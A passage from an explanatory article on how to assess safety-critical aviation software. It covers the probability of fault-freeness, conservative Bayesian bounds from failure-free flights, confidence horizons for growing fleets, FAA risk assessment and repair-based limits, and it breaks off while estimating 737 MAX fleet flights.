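The first term of the formula does not contain n, so the chance of survival never falls below P0. A P0 of 90% is therefore enough for a 90% chance of surviving either 10^8 or 10^9 flights. An engineer who relies on a failure rate instead needs a p of about 10^-9 for the same chance over 10^8 flights, and about 10^-10 over 10^9 flights.

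Strigini and Povyakalo think that 90% confidence that the software is fault-free would by itself satisfy the rule that a catastrophic failure is not anticipated in the life of the type. Rushby and colleagues use 99% as their example. The choice matters because an aircraft has more than one critical program. If it has ten, and their faults are independent, the chance that all ten are fault-free is 35% if each has a P0 of 90%, and 90% if each has a P0 of 99%.

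The floor has two other advantages over a failure rate. First, it still holds if an aircraft moves to windier routes, as long as the assessor had those winds in mind when judging the program. Such a move can raise p tenfold, but it adds no faults to the program. Second, the floor holds even if demands are linked, because fault-free software does not fail on any of them. Salako and Zhao showed that a small doubt about independence can badly damage a claim based on tests.

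A 90% floor on the chance that software is fault-free would not satisfy the public if the possible faults were bad enough. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a fault that causes a failure on 1% of flights. With a 10% chance that the fault exists, the first flight would have a one in a thousand chance of disaster. Expensive, carefully checked software has had worse faults. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) mentions early Space Shuttle software that had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. A regulator therefore also needs some evidence that q is small, and test flights can provide it.

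### Adding the clean demands

Suppose the software has completed r demands without a failure. Fault-free software was certain to do this, and faulty software had a chance of (1 − q)^r. By Bayes' rule, the chance of surviving another m demands is

[P0 + (1 − P0)(1 − q)^(r+m)] ÷ [P0 + (1 − P0)(1 − q)^r]

Nobody knows q, so a full calculation needs a prior for it. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can supply one. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and rarely learns the true failure probability of a good one.

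A prior that looks harsh can lead to overconfidence. For instance, an assessor might assume that if there is a fault, every q between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Faulty software would then fail on half of its flights on average. With a P0 of 90%, a thousand clean test flights would give this assessor 99.99% confidence that the next hundred million will be clean too. Because the assessor expected faulty software to fail almost at once, a thousand clean flights look like near-proof that there is no fault.

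Strigini and Povyakalo instead use conservative Bayesian inference, which here means finding the prior that gives the lowest chance of survival after the clean record. An assessor who is right about P0 then cannot be too optimistic, whatever the truth about q.

### Finding the least favourable prior

This prior has only one value of q. Suppose instead that there are two equally likely kinds of faulty program, one with a 90% chance of passing the test and one with a 10% chance. On average, a faulty program has a 50% chance of passing. If the future period is as long as the test, a faulty program's chance of surviving both is the average of 0.9² and 0.1², which is 41%.

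If the two kinds are replaced with a single kind that has a 50% chance of passing, a clean test is just as likely as before, so it is equally good evidence that the program is fault-free. But the chance that a faulty program survives both periods falls to 0.5², or 25%. The chance was higher with two kinds because the test removed most of the worse programs and left mainly the better ones. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the same replacement lowers the prediction or leaves it unchanged for any spread of q and any lengths of test and service. The least favourable prior therefore puts all the remaining weight, 1 − P0, on one value of q.

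The second step is to find that value. With a P0 of 90%, 1,000 clean demands and 5,000 still to come, the formula gives these results:

| q | Chance that faulty software passes the test | Probability of fault-freeness after the test | Chance that faulty software survives the next 5,000 | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004% | over 99.99% | practically zero | over 99.99% |
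| 0.001 | 36.8% | 96.1% | 0.7% | 96.1% |
| 0.00037 | 69.1% | 92.9% | 15.7% | 94.0% |
| 0.0001 | 90.5% | 90.9% | 60.7% | 96.4% |
| 0.00001 | 99.0% | 90.1% | 95.1% | 99.5% |

If q is large, the test would almost certainly have exposed the fault, so passing it is strong evidence that there is none. If q is very small, passing is almost no evidence that the software is fault-free, but a fault is also unlikely to cause a failure in the next 5,000 demands. The worst fault causes failures rarely enough to have a good chance of escaping the test, but often enough to cause one soon afterwards.

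The third step explains why the lengths themselves drop out. Write x for the chance that faulty software passes the test, (1 − q)^r. Then (1 − q)^(r+m) is x^(1+m/r), and the chance of survival becomes

[P0 + (1 − P0) x^(1+m/r)] ÷ [P0 + (1 − P0) x]

As q runs from 0 to 1, x runs from 1 to 0, whatever the length of the test. Finding the worst q is therefore the same as finding the worst x, and the worst-case result depends only on P0 and m/r. For a given P0, a thousand failure-free demands support a claim about the next five thousand exactly as well as a million support one about the next five million.

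Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero shows that the lowest value is (1 + m/r) x^(m/r), with x taken at its worst. For a P0 of 90% and m = 5r, the worst x is about 0.690, which gives

6 × 0.690^5 ≈ 0.94

Bishop and colleagues give the same figure. Other combinations give these lower bounds:

| Future demands ÷ past demands (m/r) | P0 = 50% | P0 = 90% | P0 = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
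| 1 | 82.8% | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| 5 | 65.2% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 59.6% | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 51.6% | 90.5% | 99.1% |
| 100,000 | 50.0% | 90.0% | 99.0% |

### A thousand test flights and a hundred million to come

The last row describes a new airliner with 1,000 test flights behind it and 10^8 flights ahead. With a P0 of 90%, the bound is 90.001%, so the tests have added a thousandth of a percentage point to what the assessor believed before the first flight. The least favourable q is about 1.2 × 10^-7 per flight. Such a fault has a 99.99% chance of going undetected in the test flights, and would then cause about twelve failures over the life of the fleet.

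Raising the bound to 94% would take 20 million clean flights. Rushby and colleagues remark that for a P0 above 90%, survival is "well above the floor" if r is more than a tenth of all flights, past and future. At exactly a tenth, the bound is 93%, so ten million clean flights out of a hundred million would reduce the risk from 10% to about 7%, which seems a modest improvement.

The same thousand flights justify much more confidence over a short period, because they support a 97% chance of completing the next thousand without a failure. Bishop and colleagues calculate the P0 that an assessor needs for 95% confidence. If the future period is a hundred times as long as the past one, P0 must already be about 95%. If the two are equally long, 82% is enough, and if the future period is only a twenty-fifth as long, 7% is enough.

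The least favourable prior is specific to one question about one record, and does not describe what anyone believes about the software. The worst q was 3.7 × 10^-4 for the next 5,000 demands and 1.2 × 10^-7 for the next hundred million, although the assessor's beliefs were the same. In the example with 5,000 demands to come, the probability of fault-freeness rose to 92.9%, but an assessor may not use that number in later calculations as a cautious estimate, because a fault with a tiny q would have left it at 90%. When more clean demands arrive, the assessor has to repeat the calculation from the original P0 with the whole record.

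### Where P0 could come from

For a lifetime claim, the calculation returns almost exactly the P0 that the assessor entered. Rushby and colleagues call their account the first scientific explanation of how software certification works in some industries. It fits the practice of certifiers, who ask for evidence about faults rather than a failure rate. But certifiers could do this whether the true P0 was 99% or 60%.

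At a 2014 workshop in Newcastle, Rushby and colleagues proposed two ways to get a first estimate. One was to ask certifiers. A typical question would describe 100 programs that had met all seven objectives in one section of DO-178C, the aviation software guidelines, and ask how many might ever fail because of a particular kind of mistake in their detailed requirements. The other was to count how many such systems had been in service without ever failing. They also planned to show certifiers the completed model and ask whether they found it believable.

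Suppose the certifiers considered ten such groups of objectives, which together covered every kind of fault, and answered "one in a hundred" for each. The chances of a fault would add up to at most 10%, so P0 would be at least 90%. For P0 to be at least 99%, the average answer would have to be one in a thousand, which is hard to give in reply to a question about a hundred programs. The certifiers would also be making the kind of judgement that Strigini and Povyakalo distrust, because certifiers seldom find out whether they were right.

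Counting systems avoids this problem but requires many systems. The rule of three applies to systems as well as to flights. If 30 comparable systems have all had long lives without a failure, an assessor can be 95% confident that at least 90% of such systems do. To have the same confidence about at least 99% of them, the assessor would need 300 systems with no failures.

Neither experiment seems to have led to published results. Eight years later, Bishop and colleagues still wanted case studies on how to choose the values from evidence available before operation. Graydon, who wrote NASA's report on the workshop, found that little was known about whether standards for safety-critical software work. Graydon and Holloway make the same point in a later paper, *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, though they accept that aviation software has a good safety record.

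### Past products that might have had faults

A manufacturer might base P0 on its record with similar products. Strigini and Povyakalo also describe basing it on the checks, if the manufacturer knows roughly how many faults its programs have before checking and what share of them the checks catch. If a program starts with ten faults and the checks independently catch each one with a probability of 99%, the chance that none remains is 0.99^10, or about 90%.

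Both arguments need facts that nobody has. A clean record does not prove that a past product was fault-free, and a count of the faults in past programs leaves out those that nobody found.

In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (2018), Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues try to learn about P0 from failure-free records without assuming that the earlier products were fault-free. In their simplest example, any faulty product fails once in 1,000 demands. The assessor begins with a 5% doubt that the process gives fault-free software at least 90% of the time, and a 10% doubt that it does so 99% of the time. After ten earlier products have each completed 10,000 demands without a failure, the 5% doubt falls only to 2%.

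Ten products are too few to tell a good process from a very good one. A process that succeeds 90% of the time has a 35% chance of producing ten fault-free programs in a row, and one that succeeds 99% of the time has a 90% chance. With fifty products, those chances fall to 0.5% and 61%, and the doubt falls to 0.05%. Giving each of the ten products a hundred times as many demands makes almost no difference, because 10,000 were already enough to expose a fault of that size. If faulty products fail only once in a million demands, ten records of 10,000 demands each hardly reduce the doubt.

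With fewer assumptions about the faulty products, good records can even increase the doubt, which rises from 5% to 5.7% in one of Zhao and colleagues' examples. A process that makes no faulty products would be expected to produce clean records, but so would one whose faulty products are all very reliable. If the assessor's stated beliefs don't limit that second possibility enough, the records raise its probability the most. Further beliefs can remove the problem, but they include an upper limit on how often the process produces a faulty product that still passes, and it is hard to see how anyone would know that limit. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that few companies will have close to fifty similar products.

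### Proofs and simple backups

Mathematical proof looks like a more direct source of P0. Rushby notes that engineers may translate the requirements into mathematics incorrectly or leave gaps between the part they proved and the program that runs, and that the proving tool may have a bug. He thinks an assessor could reasonably put the probability of each of the first two at about 10^-4 and the third at 10^-5 or less. The total is about 2 × 10^-4, which gives a P0 of about 99.98%.

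These figures are judgements from experience, not measurements. Rushby considers wrong requirements the main source of failures, but he leaves them out because, he argues, they would undermine the safety case for the entire system and not just the proof. If there is a 1% chance that the requirements are dangerously wrong, P0 cannot be higher than 99%, however good the proof is.

Rushby has small, simple programs in mind, such as a monitor that watches a more complex main program and takes over if something goes wrong. Using P0 for the monitor avoids the problem of shared difficult inputs that undermined N-version programming, because whether the monitor has a fault does not depend on the next input. Even if a faulty monitor fails every time the main program does, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most the main program's p multiplied by the probability that the monitor is faulty.

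*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* works through an example with 10^-3 for each, which gives 10^-6. It then adds 10^-5 for mistakes that could defeat both at once, such as a misunderstood requirement. Most of the total, 1.1 × 10^-5, comes from that allowance. The method also depends on the monitor being simple enough for a high P0 to be believable, and on the system having a safe state. A reactor can shut down, but an airliner has no equivalent in flight because its controls have to keep working.

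### Software that is nearly fault-free

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest a repair for the problem that nobody can know a past product to be fault-free. After long and successful service, an assessor can at least believe that its p was either zero or very small. If several similar products have such records, the assessor may be 90% confident, say, that the new one is also no worse than some tiny value s. This "quasi-fault-freeness" takes the place of fault-freeness in the calculation, and the floor becomes

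0.9 × (1 − s)^n

This floor falls as n grows. If s is 10^-8, the floor is still 89.9% after 100,000 flights, but only 33% after 10^8. Keeping it at 89% for 10^8 flights requires an s of 10^-10, and by the 3/b rule, supporting that value for even one earlier product would take 30 billion failure-free flights. The 200 million flights of the A320 family support a value of about 1.5 × 10^-8. The repair therefore works well for a new type's early service, but covering its whole life again requires a failure probability too small to measure.

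Bishop and colleagues also point out that the cautious calculation treats the good case as if p were exactly s, however much clean service accumulates. An assessor who began with an s of 10^-3 would still have to assume a p of at least 10^-3 after a billion clean demands, which nobody would believe. To justify a smaller s, the assessor has to bring in other evidence along the way, such as further analysis or simulation.

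### After a failure

One failure caused by a design fault proves that the software is not fault-free, so P0 drops to zero. The bound on future survival then depends only on q. The assessor has assumed nothing about q, so the worst case is a q as close to 1 as possible, and the bound falls to zero even if the failure was the only one in a hundred million flights.

Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage. When a product fails after people thought it was free of design faults, its operators normally take it out of service until someone has fixed the fault, shown that the failure had another cause, or shown that the fault is rare enough to tolerate. In each case the old argument for its safety no longer holds.

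*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to software that has already failed. To get a lower bound above zero on the chance of surviving future demands, the assessor must have stated beforehand how likely p is to be small but not zero. In one example, the assessor is 90% sure that the software is fault-free, gives 9% to values of p up to 10^-6, and gives 0.9% to values between 10^-6 and 10^-5. A failure shows that the software is not fault-free, so the 90% no longer contributes to the bound. The 9% doesn't contribute either, because the least favourable prior puts it so close to zero that it cannot account for the failure. Only the 0.9% contributes, and the least favourable prior puts it at 10^-5. However long the software then runs without another failure, the bound for the next 10,000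 demands cannot rise above 90.5%. If the two bands end at 10^-5 and 10^-3 instead, the limit is 0.005%.

The number of demands needed also depends heavily on the prior. Salako and Muhammad calculate, for two assessors, the number needed for a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands. The first assessor treats all values of p as equally likely. The second states only the probabilities that this uniform prior gives to three ranges of p, with boundaries at 10^-6 and 10^-4, and assumes the worst within each range.

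| Failures so far | Total demands, all values equally likely | Total demands, least favourable prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 5 | 27,734 | 147,800 |

The table is also relevant to Littlewood's advice to restart the count after a repair. Suppose the software fails on its 1,000th demand and engineers fix the fault. With all values of p equally likely, restarting from zero requires 4,602 more failure-free demands. Keeping the failure and the 999 successes in the record, and assuming that the repair changed nothing, requires 8,229 more. Salako and Muhammad cite an earlier paper by Littlewood and Wright, which showed that keeping the record is stricter in general. But this holds only if the repair did no harm, and Littlewood advised discarding the old record because the repair might introduce a new and worse fault.

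## A growing fleet: why certification can be judged over the next few months

A new airliner type builds up its hundred million flights gradually. In its first months it may fly for only one or two airlines while the factory delivers a few aircraft at a time. Rushby and colleagues argue that certifiers therefore need confidence in only about the first six months of operation, when the fleet will be small. If that period passes without a failure, it becomes evidence for the next six months, when the fleet will be larger. If a fault appears, the authorities can ground the fleet and have it fixed, as Rushby and colleagues note in the slides for their 2014 talk.

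### The first two years

Suppose an assessor gives the new software a P0 of 90%, and the type has made 1,000 test flights without a failure. Fifteen aircraft, each flying as often as the average A320, would make about 9,000 flights in six months. This is nine times the existing record, so the worst-case formula (1 + m/r) x^(m/r) gives a chance of survival of at least

10 × 0.768^9 ≈ 0.93

Here 0.768 is the chance that software with the least favourable fault would have passed the test flights.

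If the 9,000 flights are also clean, the record grows to 10,000. Sixty-six aircraft would make about 40,000 flights in the following six months, four times the new record, and the bound becomes

5 × 0.6593^4 ≈ 0.945

The last two rows below continue the example with plausible fleet sizes.

| Period | Clean flights so far | Flights in the period | Ratio | Chance of no failure in the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
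| Months 1–6 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 9 | at least 92.9% |
| Months 7–12 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 4 | at least 94.5% |
| Months 13–18 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 2 | at least 96.0% |
| Months 19–24 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 1 | at least 97.4% |

The bound rises even though each period has more flights than the last. It depends only on the ratio of a period's flights to all earlier flights, and that ratio falls because no factory can sustain ninefold growth. After five years of steady deliveries, the next six months add only about a fifth to the total number of flights, and the bound for those six months is 99.3%.

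On SRI International's web page *Assurance cases*, Rushby offers a rule of thumb that with a P0 of 90%, a clean record supports reasonable confidence in about ten times as much future operation. Without any confidence from assurance, he says, it barely supports confidence in an equal amount. At a ratio of ten, though, the lower bound on the probability of operating without failure is 92.7%, and the assessor already had 90 of those percentage points before the first flight.

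### The confidence horizon

Bishop and colleagues choose an acceptable chance of a mishap and work out how much future operation stays within it. They call this amount the confidence horizon and express it as a multiple, k, of past operation. Their main example is automated vehicles, but the method applies to any new system.

The P0 needed for a given k follows from the same worst-case formula. If c is the required confidence that no mishap will occur, then

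x = (c ÷ (1 + k))^(1/k)

P0 ÷ (1 − P0) = k x^(k+1) ÷ (1 − c)

For 95% confidence over five times the past operation, x is 0.692 and the right-hand side is about 11. The assessor must therefore think fault-freeness eleven times as likely as a fault, which is a P0 of 92%. Bishop and colleagues give these values, rounded here to whole percentages where possible:

| Horizon ÷ past operation (k) | P0 for 90% confidence | P0 for 95% confidence | P0 for 99% confidence |
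|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 72% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 0.04 | 0.9% | 7% | 53% |

The higher P0 is, the faster a fleet can grow. An assessor who wants 95% confidence at every step and starts with a P0 of 92% can let total operation grow sixfold each time, reaching a hundred million flights from 1,000 in seven steps. With a P0 of 50%, total operation can grow by only a fifth each time, and the same increase takes 64 steps.

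### Turning flights into months

Regulators and manufacturers plan in months, so they need to know how many months the fleet will take to reach its horizon. If the fleet stays the same size, the horizon in calendar time is k times the time already elapsed. With a k of 5, two months without a failure support a judgment about the next ten.

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. Suppose a factory delivers v aircraft a month, and each makes u flights a month from the day it arrives. After t months the fleet has made vut²/2 flights. The horizon h ends when the total is k + 1 times as large, so

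(t + h)² = (k + 1) t²

h = (√(k + 1) − 1) t

When k is 5, h is 1.45t, so one year without failures supports about another seventeen months of flying. The delivery rate cancels out, so a factory that delivers fifty aircraft a month gets the same horizon as one that delivers five, as long as each keeps its rate constant.

A sudden increase in the production rate does shorten the horizon. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, production quadruples after five years, and the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5 and takes until year eight to recover. If the assessor knows about the increase beforehand, it should begin to affect the horizon much earlier, because by the end of year two the horizon reaches year five, and any extension beyond that includes flights by the additional aircraft.

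Their most detailed example is a fleet of specialised vehicles for a restricted site such as a mine. Five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, which makes 120 vehicle-months. With a k of 5, this supports another 600. Five vehicles would take ten years to use that up. But if ten new vehicles enter service every month, the fleet has 15 vehicles in the first month, 25 in the second and 105 in the tenth, and

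15 + 25 + 35 + … + 105 = 600

The horizon has dropped from ten years to ten months. If that seems too little time to notice problems and act on them, the manufacturer can grow the fleet in stages. If it adds three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months, but the fleet has only 41 vehicles at the end of the first year instead of 125.

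Eventually the horizon reaches the end of the fleet's life. With a k of 5, this happens when the fleet has completed a sixth of its lifetime operation. For the site vehicles, that is after about thirteen years out of forty-one. The A320 family is projected to make 600 million flights, and it probably completed a sixth of them, 100 million, around 2017, almost thirty years after entering service. If the design had stayed the same throughout, an assessor with a P0 of 92% could then have made a lifetime claim with 95% confidence.

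### From short periods to a whole life

Each period's figure assumes no failures in earlier periods, so the 94.5% for months 7 to 12 applies only to a type that got through its first six months. A certifier who wants the chance of getting through both periods might multiply 92.9% by 94.5%, which gives about 88%. That is too low, because fault-free software would survive both periods, so the chance must be at least the P0 of 90%.

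The product is too low because each bound in it is calculated for a different worst fault. The worst fault for the first period appears on about one flight in 3,800 and the worst for the second on about one in 24,000, but no fault can have both rates. A single calculation for all 49,000 flights gives 90.9%. The discrepancy grows with the number of steps. A type goes from 1,000 flights to a hundred million in five tenfold steps. Multiplying the bounds for those steps gives 69%, while the correct bound for the whole period is just over 90%.

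So the chance that the type ever fails is at most 1 − P0, or 10%, and dividing its life into shorter approval periods does not reduce that chance. If a hundred types each had a P0 of 90%, about ten would contain a dangerous fault. A regulator could reasonably approve each of the hundred for its next six months, again and again, and still see up to ten eventually fail. A series of sound short-term approvals therefore does not provide the whole-life proof that the law's wording requires.

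Starting with a small fleet limits how much damage a fault can do before anyone reacts. A fault that destroys the aircraft on one flight in 10,000 would cause nearly four crashes a day in a fleet as busy as today's A320 family, which makes about 38,000 flights a day. Fifteen aircraft make about 50 flights a day, so the same fault would cause a crash about every 200 days, and investigators would have time to ground the fleet before a second one. This benefit doesn't depend on P0, and it is probably the best reason for introducing a new design slowly.

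### The risk to early passengers

A 93% chance of no catastrophe in six months is poor by airline standards. Spread over 9,000 flights, the remaining 7% chance of a catastrophe is about eight in a million per flight, more than forty times the recent rate of fatal accidents from all causes. This figure is an upper limit, and the true risk may be close to zero, but an assessor who knows only P0 and the clean record cannot rule out a risk that high.

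Some safety arguments turn out to be wrong after regulators accept them, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Regulators still usually treat an accepted argument as true, which Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini criticise in *New systems, inevitable doubt, actual risk* (2023). They imagine an argument that the probability of a mishap is at most one in a million per mission, and give it a 90% chance of being correct. If it is wrong, the probability could be anything, so the risk on the first mission lies between almost zero and one in ten.

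Failure-free flights quickly reduce that upper limit. In the fault-freeness calculation, the worst-case probability of failure on the next flight is about 0.039 divided by the number of failure-free flights so far if P0 is 90%, and about 0.0037 divided by that number if P0 is 99%.

| Clean flights so far | Worst-case chance of disaster on the next flight, P0 = 90% | The same, P0 = 99% |
|---|---|---|
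| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 50,000 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 14 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 270 million |

If P0 is 90%, the type needs about 220,000 clean flights before the limit falls to the all-causes rate of one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights. If P0 is 99%, it needs about 21,000. The short-horizon argument is therefore much stronger at 99%, but nobody has shown whether 90% or 99% better describes certified software.

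Bishop and colleagues suggest protecting the first users with a "backup" argument, which would make a much weaker claim about p but deserve much more confidence. For example, if simple tests and simulation made it almost certain that p is no worse than 10^-4 even if the main argument fails, the first-flight risk would fall from one in ten to about one in 100,000. After many failure-free flights, the backup adds almost nothing, because those flights have already ruled out a p above 10^-4.

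### Age, routes and weather

The first months of service are not a random sample of a type's life. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter operation, and note that a small fleet cannot visit every region where a large one will operate. If an aircraft enters service in April with one airline, it may meet no snow in its first six months, so the assessor has only P0 to rely on for any fault that snow would trigger.

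Milder changes also weaken the bound. Suppose that in months 7 to 12 the aircraft moves to routes where the conditions that trigger faults are ten times as common. The 40,000 flights then carry as much risk from those faults as 400,000 flights on the old routes. The effective ratio of future to past flights rises from 4 to 40, and the bound falls from 94.5% to 91.0%.

Age is harder to deal with, because a growing fleet is young. After six months of deliveries, no aircraft is more than six months old, however many flights the fleet has made. Over the next six months, the oldest aircraft will reach ages that none has reached before. A crack that starts after an aircraft has made 20,000 flights, or a counter that overflows after a year without a restart, can't appear in the early record, however many new aircraft join the fleet.

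Regulators handle the ageing of physical parts separately. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM 21.A.3B(b) Determination of an unsafe condition*, lists ageing among the reasons a component may fail more often than expected, along with corrosion, vibration and other effects of a harsh environment. For the airframe, EASA's *AMC 20-20A Continuing structural integrity programme* lists further guidance on fatigue, inspections and a "limit of validity", the amount of flying for which engineers have shown that widespread fatigue damage is unlikely. Treating ageing separately is sensible because engineers can load a test airframe far faster than an airline would and keep it years ahead of the fleet. The short-horizon argument suits software better because software does not wear out, though it can still contain faults that depend on elapsed time.

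Software updates create another difficulty, because the argument needs a small early fleet and an update can go to thousands of aircraft within weeks. The 6,000 aircraft potentially affected by the A320's L104 software make about 20,000 flights a day. If a thousand test flights justify the next 9,000, a fleet that size would complete those 9,000 in about eleven hours. If an airline group installed the update on fifteen aircraft first, they would take six months to make the same number of flights.

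Bishop and colleagues say that an assessor can keep using the old version's record if convincing evidence shows that the change did not make the system less safe. L104, which was meant to improve safety, shows why that evidence must be strong. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that combines the operating record from before a change with prior confidence that the system is free of faults. This helps most when there is little experience since the change.

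### Whether regulators reason this way

Rushby and colleagues claim that their account is consistent with what certifiers do, but the rules describe the decision differently. Section 25.1309 refers to the total operational life of the type. It sets no six-month expiry and no limit on how many aircraft the manufacturer may deliver. Fleets start small mainly because factories take time to build aircraft. Certifiers don't have to make a new decision before the second six months, because operation continues unless someone finds a reason to stop it.

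The standards do not contain a P0 either. In the online discussion where Ladkin quoted Lloyd and Tye, Daniels cited ARP4754B, the industry guideline for developing aircraft systems, which states there is "no direct correlation" between a function's assurance level and numerical probabilities.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini suggest several reasons why regulators prefer to treat a verified claim as true. Doing so is simpler, and it avoids having to defend a decision that sounds like gambling with lives. People may accept that "safe" means a low probability of an accident, yet dislike being told that the probability itself is uncertain. The researchers also wonder whether the fiction that a verified claim is certainly true has benefits, such as making some kinds of corruption harder.

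Once a problem has appeared in service, however, the FAA does calculate risk over short periods. It describes its method in the *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, which it released as a draft for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). Engineers estimate the risk to the fleet over the next 90 days and use it to set priorities. They also calculate how many days the fleet can fly before the expected number of deaths reaches a guideline of three, which helps managers schedule the repair.

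Take a fault that occurs once in a million flight hours, in a fleet of 500 aircraft that each fly eight hours a day. Suppose that one occurrence in a hundred leads to an accident, and that half of the 150 people on board die. The expected number of deaths per day is

10^-6 × 8 × 500 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 150 = 0.003

The fleet reaches the guideline after 1,000 days, and the 90-day figure is 0.27 deaths. With twice as many aircraft, it would take 500 days. This period resembles a confidence horizon, but service without failures does not extend it unless the engineers revise their estimate of the failure rate. For parts that wear out, they use a calculation in which the rate changes with age.

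The FAA also tells engineers not to use deliberately conservative estimates, because these could make a problem look worse than it is and divert limited resources. It recommends repeating the calculation with high and low values when the inputs are very uncertain. Three years before the draft, the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) criticised the lack of explicit guidance on how uncertainty should affect these decisions.

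The FAA forbids using the handbook to validate or invalidate an earlier certification. So the FAA reasons about known faults over short periods, but the certificate still depends on a claim about the whole life of the type. The 2014 argument seems to be a good explanation of why the system can work, but a less convincing account of what certifiers are thinking. In practice, incident reports and groundings play the role that repeated approvals play in that argument.

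### Removing each fault after it appears

The confidence horizon disappears at the first failure, but real fleets usually return to service after a repair. Bishop (2013) accounts for these repairs in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*. A replacement for a worn part can also wear out and fail, but a design fault is gone once engineers have removed it from every aircraft. The number of faults therefore limits the number of failures, however long the fleet flies.

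Suppose that after each failure, engineers have a probability f of finding the fault and repairing it correctly. If f is one half, they remove half of all faults after the first failure and another quarter after the second. On average a fault causes 1/f failures before it is gone. If the software starts with N dangerous faults, and a is the chance that a failure leads to an accident, then over the whole life of the fleet

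expected failures ≤ N/f

expected accidents ≤ Na/f

Neither limit depends on the failure rate or the number of flights. A wrong estimate of the failure rate therefore does not invalidate either limit, even if the error comes from a wrong specification, as long as N includes faults in the specification.

In Bishop's example, a piece of flight equipment has one dangerous fault. Diagnosis relies on recordings from the flight, so he sets f at only 0.1. He sets a at 0.001 because backups and pilots can deal with most failures. On average, the fault then causes at most ten failures and 0.01 accidents.

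This assumes that nothing else fails while engineers work on the problem, which in practice means grounding the fleet after every dangerous failure. Bishop also considers a fleet that keeps flying. If the fleet grows by ten units a month, and each unit is in use 60% of the time with a failure rate of 10^-4 per hour, a one-month delay in each repair raises the expected number of failures from 10 to 13, and a three-month delay raises it to 21.

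His model gives these results for five years of sales with a three-month delay:

| Failures per hour | Expected accidents if nobody repairs the fault | Upper limit with repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 7.9 | 0.058 |
| 10^-4 | 0.79 | 0.021 |
| 10^-5 | 0.079 | 0.013 |

Lowering the failure rate a hundredfold reduces the limit by a factor of less than five. Once the rate reaches a modest level that testers can demonstrate, adding a backup, or recording better flight data so that engineers find the fault sooner, may be more useful than lowering the rate further.

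Bishop converts the middle row into 1.3 × 10^-9 accidents per hour, close to the aviation target. He uses 16 million operating hours, but his growth formula gives about 8 million, which doubles the rate to about 2.6 × 10^-9. Even this higher rate is nearly forty times lower than the 10^-7 per hour he gets without repairs.

The value of a matters much more than this factor of two. If every failure destroys the aircraft, a is 1, and each fault can still cause one crash even with perfect diagnosis. The argument works only for faults that usually show up in an incident people survive. The JetBlue flight in 2025 was such an incident, and Airbus and the regulators acted 29 days later, before any aircraft was lost. Investigators could examine a working aircraft and its recordings and interview the crew. Such evidence would have been harder to get after a crash at sea.

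Bishop also assumes that repairs add no new faults. If one successful repair in five introduced another dangerous fault, the expected total would rise by a quarter, and if every one did, there would be no limit. Bishop assumes too that the chance of a successful repair stays the same after each failure. That chance may well rise as evidence accumulates, which would make the limit pessimistic, but a fault that leaves no trace in the recordings could stay hidden indefinitely.

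Bishop acknowledges that early users might face a higher risk than later ones and that regulators do not accept this kind of argument. He suggests using it to support a claim that the software is fault-free. If the software has a 90% chance of being fault-free (P0) and otherwise has one fault, the expected number of accidents over the life of the fleet in the middle row falls from 0.021 to about 0.002. If one failure in ten led to an accident instead of one in a thousand, the expected number would be about 0.2.

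## The Boeing 737 MAX and Concorde: when early service proved the claim wrong

Bishop's limit on accidents depends on the chance that a dangerous failure ends in a crash. The FAA had to estimate that chance in late 2018, after a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea. It put the chance at one in a hundred and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months after the first.

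### Flights before each crash

The MAX is the fourth generation of the 737, a single-aisle jet that the FAA first certified in 1967. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's report on its 18-month inquiry, the FAA approved the MAX on 8 March 2017, and Malindo Air of Malaysia began passenger flights with it that May. Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing everyone on board both aircraft.

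The size of the MAX fleet allows a rough estimate of how many flights it had made. Airlines had 387 of the aircraft at the time of the second crash. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 of these since the first crash, in October 2018, so airlines had about 240 then. The estimates below assume steady deliveries within each period and either 3.3 flights a day per aircraft, the average for the A320 family, or a busier five.

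| | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian Airlines 302 |
|---|---|---|
| Months since the first passenger flight | 17 | 22 |
| MAX aircraft delivered | about 240 | 387 |
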